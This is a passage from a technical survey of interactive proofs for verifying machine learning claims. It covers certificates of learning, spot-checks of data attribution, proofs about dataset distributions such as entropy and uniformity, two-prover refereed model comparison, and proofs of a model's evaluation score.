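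This argument doesn't depend on where the firm's data came from. A hospital can check a model trained in another country, and if the certificate passes, the guarantee holds for the hospital's own patients. A rejection is harder to interpret, since the firm may have cheated or the two populations may just differ.

The hospital can also run the check with differential privacy, which limits how much the result reveals about any one patient. Answering all k queries privately could take far more data, but the hospital only has to report whether the largest discrepancy is too big, which takes few extra examples at ordinary levels of privacy.

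### Algorithms that use randomness

If an algorithm tosses coins, for instance to set a network's starting weights, a dishonest firm could try many sequences of tosses and publish the one that leads to a bad model. Ngo and Kim prevent the firm from choosing the tosses freely by deriving them from a cryptographic hash of the record of the run so far. The proof assumes that the hash function is perfectly random and that the firm can evaluate it only a limited number of times.

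The protection weakens quickly as the algorithm needs fresh randomness at more stages. With t evaluations and ℓ stages, the bound on the chance of successful cheating is multiplied by the binomial coefficient (t + ℓ choose ℓ). For a billion evaluations, this factor is about a billion with one stage and more than 10⁸³ with ten. The theorem therefore covers algorithms with a small, fixed number of stages. A network with random starting weights and deterministic training needs only one stage, but stochastic gradient descent needs a very large number because it picks random examples at every step.

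The algorithm must also work when the oracle knows its coin tosses, because the firm sees them and can choose its errors, within τ, to do the most damage. A client can avoid this requirement by going back to an interactive protocol, in which it tosses the coins privately and sends the firm one query at a time.

### What the checker still has to compute

Certificates save data but not computing time, because the user has to rerun the algorithm to check them. A user without enough computing power to train a model therefore can't check its certificate.

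Ngo and Kim also show that verification through statistical queries can't be efficient for every task. For a class of VC dimension d, the verifier needs at least on the order of √d/ε² examples. But a verifier that makes k statistical queries of tolerance τ can check them all with about log(k)/τ² examples. If τ is about as large as ε, these bounds imply that log k is at least of order √d, so the verifier must make 2^Ω(√d) queries. For d = 10,000, that is about 10³⁰ queries if the hidden constant is 1. The result applies to protocols that reveal the queries to the prover. It doesn't rule out efficient protocols such as the one for unions of intervals, whose verifier works with the examples themselves.

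### Spot-checking who contributed what

A related protocol reduces the computing a checker needs to verify data attribution, which measures how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. A firm could use these measurements to decide how much to pay the people who supplied the data. Accurate methods retrain the model on many random subsets of the data, and one project trained three million small image classifiers this way. These methods give each example a score, and the sum of the scores in any subset should predict how a model trained on that subset behaves.

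A firm could halve its payments by halving all the scores. Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025), in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, point out that the client couldn't detect this by measuring the scores' prediction error, because here too the client doesn't know the smallest possible error. An existing algorithm can estimate this minimum without finding the best scores, but it takes on the order of 1/ε³ retrainings.

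In their protocol, the client sends the firm a list of about 1/ε³ random subsets, each with a seed that fixes the randomness of training. The firm returns the trained models and its scores. The client secretly picks about 1/ε² of the subsets, repeats the training on them and stops if any model doesn't match the firm's. Otherwise, it uses the firm's models to estimate the smallest possible error and compares this with the error of the firm's scores. The client retrains about a fraction ε of the models, so it will probably catch a firm that falsifies many more than 1/ε models. A smaller number of false models barely affects the estimate.

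For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the client retrains the model 10,000 times instead of a million. The number doesn't grow with the size of the dataset, but 10,000 retrainings are practical only for small models.

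## What can be verified about a dataset or a finished model?

Someone buying a dataset rather than a model may want proof of a claim about the data, such as how many different customers it covers. Picking a record at random and noting which customer it belongs to defines a probability distribution over customers, so the claim is about how many values have nonzero probability. The seller has the full dataset, but the buyer again sees only a small sample.

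In Chiesa and Gur's model, a prover claims that a distribution over N possible values has some property, such as a certain entropy. If it does, an honest prover, who knows the distribution completely, must convince the verifier with probability at least 2/3. If the distribution is more than ε in total variation distance from every distribution with the property, the verifier must reject with probability at least 2/3, whatever the prover does.

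With a prover's help, a verifier can check some claims about a dataset using few samples. To show that at most half of N possible values occur, the prover lists the ones that do, and the verifier checks that its own samples are all on the list. If every list of N/2 values misses at least 10% of the data, 30 samples will include a value missing from the list with probability above 95%. Without a prover, the verifier would need on the order of N/log N samples.

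For any other property, the prover can send a complete description of the distribution. The verifier checks that the description has the property and then runs an identity test with about √N/ε² samples, as in the protocol for unions of intervals. But the verifier has to read a message of about N log N bits.

### Why proving uniformity takes √N samples

Suppose the prover claims that all N values are equally likely. Only one distribution fits this claim, and the verifier already knows it, so the verifier can simulate the honest prover, as in the argument behind the √d/ε² bound. The protocol then becomes an ordinary uniformity test, which needs on the order of √N/ε² samples.

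Like verifying uniformity, verifying the number of values that occur in the data or the entropy takes about √N samples. As in the hard case for proper verification, a verifier with far fewer than √N samples can't tell data spread evenly over all N values from data spread evenly over an unknown half of them, though the two differ by a factor of two in the number of values and by one bit in entropy.

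Biswas and colleagues avoid the bound by letting the verifier request random samples from a subset of values that it chooses. The number of samples then grows only as a power of log N. But a buyer would need a trustworthy source to answer these requests.

### How the prover supplies the missing probabilities

Herman and Rothblum (2022), in *Verifying The Unseen*, reduced the length of the messages and the verifier's running time to about √N as well. Their protocol works for label-invariant properties, which don't change when the values are renamed, such as entropy, the number of distinct values and the distance from uniform. Estimating any of these without a prover takes on the order of N/log N samples. With a million possible values, the verifier needs a thousand samples instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

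A label-invariant property depends only on how much of the data comes from values of each probability. The protocol sorts the values into buckets, so that the probabilities within a bucket differ by, say, 10% at most. About 140 such buckets cover everything from one in a million to certainty. The verifier can't estimate the probability of a value that it has seen once, so it asks the prover:

1. The verifier draws about √N samples and sends them to the prover.
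2. The prover assigns each sample to a bucket. The share of samples in each bucket gives a claimed histogram of the distribution.
3. The verifier draws fresh samples and counts how often the values in each bucket turn up again. It rejects if the count doesn't fit the probability that the prover stated.
4. The verifier tests whether the true entropy is higher than the histogram implies.

The verifier measures the probabilities of very common values, those above roughly 1/√N, on its own, because these values appear often enough in its samples.

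Counting repeats catches a prover who overstates or understates every probability in a bucket, but not one who mixes common and rare values so that the average comes out right. Suppose there are a million possible customers, and the seller claims the data is spread evenly over 500,000 of them. In fact, half the records come from 166,667 customers with probability 3 in a million each, and the other half from 500,000 customers with probability 1 in a million each. Two random records belong to the same customer with probability 2 in a million, as the seller's claim implies. But the data covers 666,667 customers, and its entropy is about 0.21 bits higher than claimed.

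Herman and Rothblum prove that if a distribution has the right rate of repeats but is far from uniform over the claimed number of values, its entropy is always higher than the claim implies. To detect this, the verifier compresses a batch of samples into a shorter string, using a method whose output looks random only if the samples contain enough entropy. It then tosses a private coin to decide whether to send the prover this string or a truly random one, and asks which it sent, much like the colour-blind verifier with the two balls. The prover can usually tell if the entropy is as low as claimed, because compressed samples then make up a small fraction of all possible strings, but it can do little better than guess if the entropy is higher.

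The honest prover has to work out whether a given string could have come from the data. This takes at least on the order of N^(log N) steps, or more than 10⁸⁰ for a million values, so no real firm could act as the prover.

### Hiding real samples among invented ones

*Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties* (Herman and Rothblum, 2023) replaces the entropy test with one that an honest prover can feasibly run. The verifier sends a list of items, tossing a coin for each to decide whether to include a real sample or a value picked uniformly from all N. The prover must assign every item to a bucket or state that the value never occurs. The verifier still counts repeats, and now also uses the uniform picks to estimate how many values each bucket contains.

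In the example, the seller claims that half of the million possible customers appear in the data, but two-thirds of the uniform picks are customers who do. To match the claim, the seller has to deny that a quarter of those picked customers appear. The verifier rejects if the seller denies a real sample. A customer with a probability of one in a million is as likely to have come from the data as from a uniform pick, so each denial of such a customer has a one-in-two chance of causing rejection. The seller's chance of avoiding rejection after ten such denials is 1 in 1,024.

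The honest prover now needs only the approximate probability of each value, which it can estimate with roughly N samples and N steps. This is within logarithmic factors of what it would need to compute the entropy without proving anything.

### When it matters which values occur

Many claims are not label-invariant. For example, whether a model fits a dataset well depends on which inputs go with which labels. *Interactive Proofs for General Distribution Properties* (Herman and Rothblum, 2024) covers any property that a computer given the full distribution could check with little memory or in few parallel steps.

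The prover and verifier treat the distribution as a long string of bits, in which each value takes up space in proportion to its probability. They then use an existing kind of proof in which a verifier reads only a few positions of a string. Since the verifier doesn't have the string, it asks the prover for the bits at those positions, and hides among them some positions whose bits it already knows from its own samples.

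The table compares the costs for a million values, leaving out constants, logarithms and powers of 1/ε.

| Protocol | Claims covered | Verifier's samples | Bits exchanged | Honest prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiesa and Gur, full description | Any | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | Polynomial in N |
| Herman and Rothblum, 2022 | Label-invariant | 1,000 | 1,000 | More than polynomial |
| Herman and Rothblum, 2023 | Label-invariant | 1,000 | 1,000 | Roughly N |
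| Herman and Rothblum, 2024 | Checkable with little memory or in few parallel steps | 480,000 | 700,000 | Polynomial in N |

The figures in the last row come from the exponents 18/19 and 37/38. Savings this small matter only in theory, because an extra factor of log N would cancel the saving in samples unless N exceeded about 10³⁶.

With this result, a firm can prove to a client that its model has nearly the lowest error in its class on a fixed dataset of N examples, while the client samples fewer than N of them. If N is about as large as d, the client needs fewer than d examples for large enough d. The firm's training algorithm must reliably find a near-best model and run with little memory or in few parallel steps. The guarantee covers the model's error on that dataset, whereas PAC verification concerns its error on the distribution the data came from.

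Verification is much easier if the prover has limited computing power. *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (2024) covers every property that can be decided in polynomial time from a full description of the distribution, using about √N/ε² samples and similarly short messages. Soundness depends on collision-resistant hash functions, for which no one can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. The prover can use such a function to commit to a long description by sending a short string. A cheating prover with unlimited computing power could find collisions and change the description later.

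### What the verifier gains from secrecy

The 2022 and 2023 protocols depend on coin tosses that the prover can't see. *Public Coin Interactive Proofs for Label-Invariant Distribution Properties* (Herman, 2024) removes this requirement by having the verifier send only random bits that are independent of its samples. According to *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (Du, Tankala et al., 2026), this takes about N^(2/3) samples for a distribution over N values, or 10,000 when N is a million, and no one knows whether fewer would be enough.

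Chiesa and Gur proved that in any such public-coin protocol, the number of samples multiplied by the number of bits exchanged must be at least on the order of the number of samples needed without a prover. For entropy, at least one of the two must therefore be close to √N or higher.

Secret coins can remove this limit. Chiesa and Gur's example is the claim that no two neighbouring values both occur, so if 7 appears in the data, 6 and 8 don't. The verifier moves each sample up by one with probability 1/2 and asks the prover for the original value. An honest prover can always answer, because only one of the two candidates occurs. If the claim is far from true, the prover often has to guess. The verifier needs on the order of 1/ε samples regardless of N, while a test without a prover needs at least √N, up to logarithmic factors.

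### Proving that data is not uniform

*Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) shows that a verifier needs only a constant number of samples to check a claim that data is not uniform. A data seller would rarely want to prove the opposite, since anyone can generate uniform noise. The verifier tosses a coin to decide whether to send the prover a real sample or a uniform draw, then asks which it is. Herman and Rothblum had already pointed out in 2022 that this works.

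The prover's best strategy is to answer "real" when the value's probability is at least 1/N. If the total variation distance from uniform is D, the prover answers correctly with probability (1 + D)/2, which is 90% when D is 0.8 and 55% when D is 0.1. If the verifier plays 25 rounds and accepts when at least 19 answers are right, it decides wrongly less than 3% of the time in either case, whether N is a thousand or a trillion.

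The simulation argument doesn't apply here because many distributions are far from uniform, and the verifier can't work out an honest seller's answers without knowing which one the seller has. But distance from uniform is a poor measure of quality, since a dataset that repeats one worthless record a million times is about as far from uniform as possible.

Canonne and colleagues extend the method to more useful claims, such as that two columns of a table are related, which would matter to a buyer who wants to predict one column from the other. To prove this claim, the seller has to distinguish real rows from rows the verifier made by pairing the first entry of one record with the second entry of another.

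#### Keeping the seller's data secret

The protocols for label-invariant properties reveal the whole histogram to the verifier. Canonne and colleagues design a zero-knowledge version of the non-uniformity proof, meaning the verifier could have produced a nearly identical record of the conversation without the prover, using about as many samples. When the prover answers correctly, the verifier learns only the result of its own coin toss. Wrong answers can reveal something about the data, so the verifier first combines samples in a way that makes an honest prover almost always right. This step requires the square of the distance that an honest prover must prove to be greater than the distance at which the verifier must reject. For example, distances of 0.8 and 0.1 qualify, since 0.8 squared is 0.64.

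The guarantee assumes that the buyer follows the protocol. A dishonest buyer could send a value it chose and learn from the answer whether that value is more common than average. Canonne and colleagues leave open how to protect against such buyers.

#### Several sellers

Canonne and colleagues also consider two sellers who want to prove that their datasets differ, although each knows only its own. The verifier draws a sample from one of the datasets, asks one seller how probable it is in that seller's data, and passes the answer to the other seller. The other seller compares this with the sample's probability in its own data and guesses which dataset the sample came from. This protocol takes a constant number of samples but reveals one seller's data to its competitor. A second protocol prevents either seller from learning more about the other's data than it could have learned from the verifier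 alone.

Adding provers doesn't reduce the number of samples the verifier needs to check that a distribution is uniform, which remains about √N. If the claim is true, every honest prover has the same uniform distribution, so the verifier can simulate all of them itself.

In these protocols, each honest seller knows its distribution completely. In independent work from 2025, Oded Goldreich, Herman and Rothblum studied proofs that two distributions are far apart when the prover, like the verifier, has only samples. According to Canonne and colleagues, the verifier in that work can use fewer than order √N samples and the honest prover fewer than order N, and either can use fewer if the other uses more.

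### What it costs to protect the buyer's data

A buyer who doesn't trust the seller may not want to send the seller real samples, especially patient records. Du and colleagues study verification when the conversation between buyer and seller must satisfy differential privacy. Adding or removing one record can then change the probability of any conversation by at most a factor of e^α, apart from a small allowance, so a smaller α gives more protection.

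With public coins, the messages reveal nothing about the samples, so only the final decision needs protection. A general method increases the number of samples by a factor of at most about 1/α. For α = 0.1, Herman's 10,000 samples would become 100,000. Du and colleagues reduce this cost for label-invariant properties by using the small allowance in the definition. (Ngo and Kim's private check of a certificate has a similar advantage, because the user sends nothing to the firm.)

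Strict privacy removes the benefit of secret coins in protocols with one message each way. If the verifier has s samples and the privacy parameter α is at most of order 1/√s, the verifier's message hardly depends on which samples it drew. A prover who knows the distribution can then use shared random bits to produce a message that the verifier might well have sent. Du and colleagues use this to turn any such protocol into a public-coin one with about the same number of samples and bits. For s = 10,000, this requires α to be about 0.01 or less. Secret coins do help when α is of order log s, but that gives little privacy, because at α = ln(10,000) one patient's record could make a particular conversation 10,000 times as likely.

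Because of an error, a November 2026 revision of the paper withdrew its claims about private protocols that are sound only against computationally limited provers.

### Choosing between two finished models

Sometimes the client already has two models and only wants to know which is better. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) give the client two competing provers, at least one of which is honest. Their example is a researcher comparing two models that predict how proteins interact, where checking one prediction can require an expensive laboratory experiment.

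The client draws about 1/ε² random inputs and asks both provers for the correct answers and each model's predictions. If the provers disagree about anything, the client checks one disputed item and then trusts the prover who was right. If they agree, the answers are correct, because one of the provers is honest. Either way, the client needs at most one experiment to choose a model whose error is within ε of the better model's. For ε = 0.01, that is at most one experiment instead of about 10,000, ignoring constants.

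Choosing well between two models is harder when both are almost perfect. If one errs once in a billion inputs and the other twice, a random sample of 10,000 inputs will probably contain no errors. Only inputs on which the models disagree affect the comparison, and Canetti and colleagues show how the provers can help the client sample from these, however rare they are. When all inputs are equally likely, the chosen model makes at most 1 + ε times as many errors as the better one, where ε is now a relative error. The client still makes only one query to the ground truth, and the number of bits exchanged grows as 1/ε² times a polynomial in the length of an input.

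The provers may have to evaluate the models on every possible input, which takes about 10³⁰ evaluations for 100-bit inputs. Canetti and colleagues prove that a general method can't avoid exponential work if the provers can only query the models. Even with access to the models' code, the provers would need fast algorithms for problems that researchers believe are exponentially hard. The client must also be able to query the ground truth and know more about the input distribution than samples reveal. Otherwise it needs at least about 1/ε samples to choose within an additive error of ε. The client has no protection if both provers lie in the same way.

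### Checking a claimed score

A single untrusted firm can still help a client check one number, such as a model's accuracy or the share of its answers that are harmful. This is the easy half of the comparison in PAC verification because it involves only err(h), not opt, but it can be expensive if experts have to judge every answer. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) limits the work of both the honest prover and the verifier.

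Let g be the gap between the largest error the verifier must accept in a claim and the smallest error it must reject. The verifier draws about 1/g² inputs, and the model's owner evaluates the model on all of them and reports the results. The verifier checks that the average of these results fits the claim, then re-evaluates the model on about 1/g randomly chosen inputs. A false claim can pass the first check only if the owner misreports the results for at least about a fraction g of the inputs, so the verifier is likely to find a false report. For g = 0.01, ignoring constants, the owner evaluates the model on 10,000 inputs and the verifier on 100. Couteau and colleagues prove that neither the verifier's 1/g evaluations nor the total of 1/g² can be reduced by more than a constant factor.

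The verifier still needs about 1/g² inputs if it can only collect them at random and the true score isn't close to 0 or 1. If a program generates the inputs from random seeds, the two parties can specify a whole batch with one short message, and the verifier has to generate only about 1/g of them. But a score on synthetic inputs may not reflect how the model behaves with real users.

Couteau and colleagues chose these kinds of access partly because Herman and Rothblum proved in 2025 that interaction gives no useful saving for some natural properties, including uniformity, if the honest prover must also use few samples.

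Human judges don't always agree, so an honest owner would fail a spot check that required identical verdicts. The same problem arose with noisy labels, where an honest prover couldn't match the verifier's 300 known examples. Couteau and colleagues let the owner's verdicts differ from the verifier's by up to a known average rate κ. Their protocol works if g is more than 2κ, and it takes about g/(g − 2κ)² evaluations by the verifier and 1/(g − 2κ)² by the owner. If g is 0.1 and the judges disagree on 3% of answers, then, ignoring constants, the verifier evaluates about 63 answers and the owner 625, compared with 10 and 100 if the judges always agreed. If the judges disagree on 5% or more, the guarantee no longer applies.
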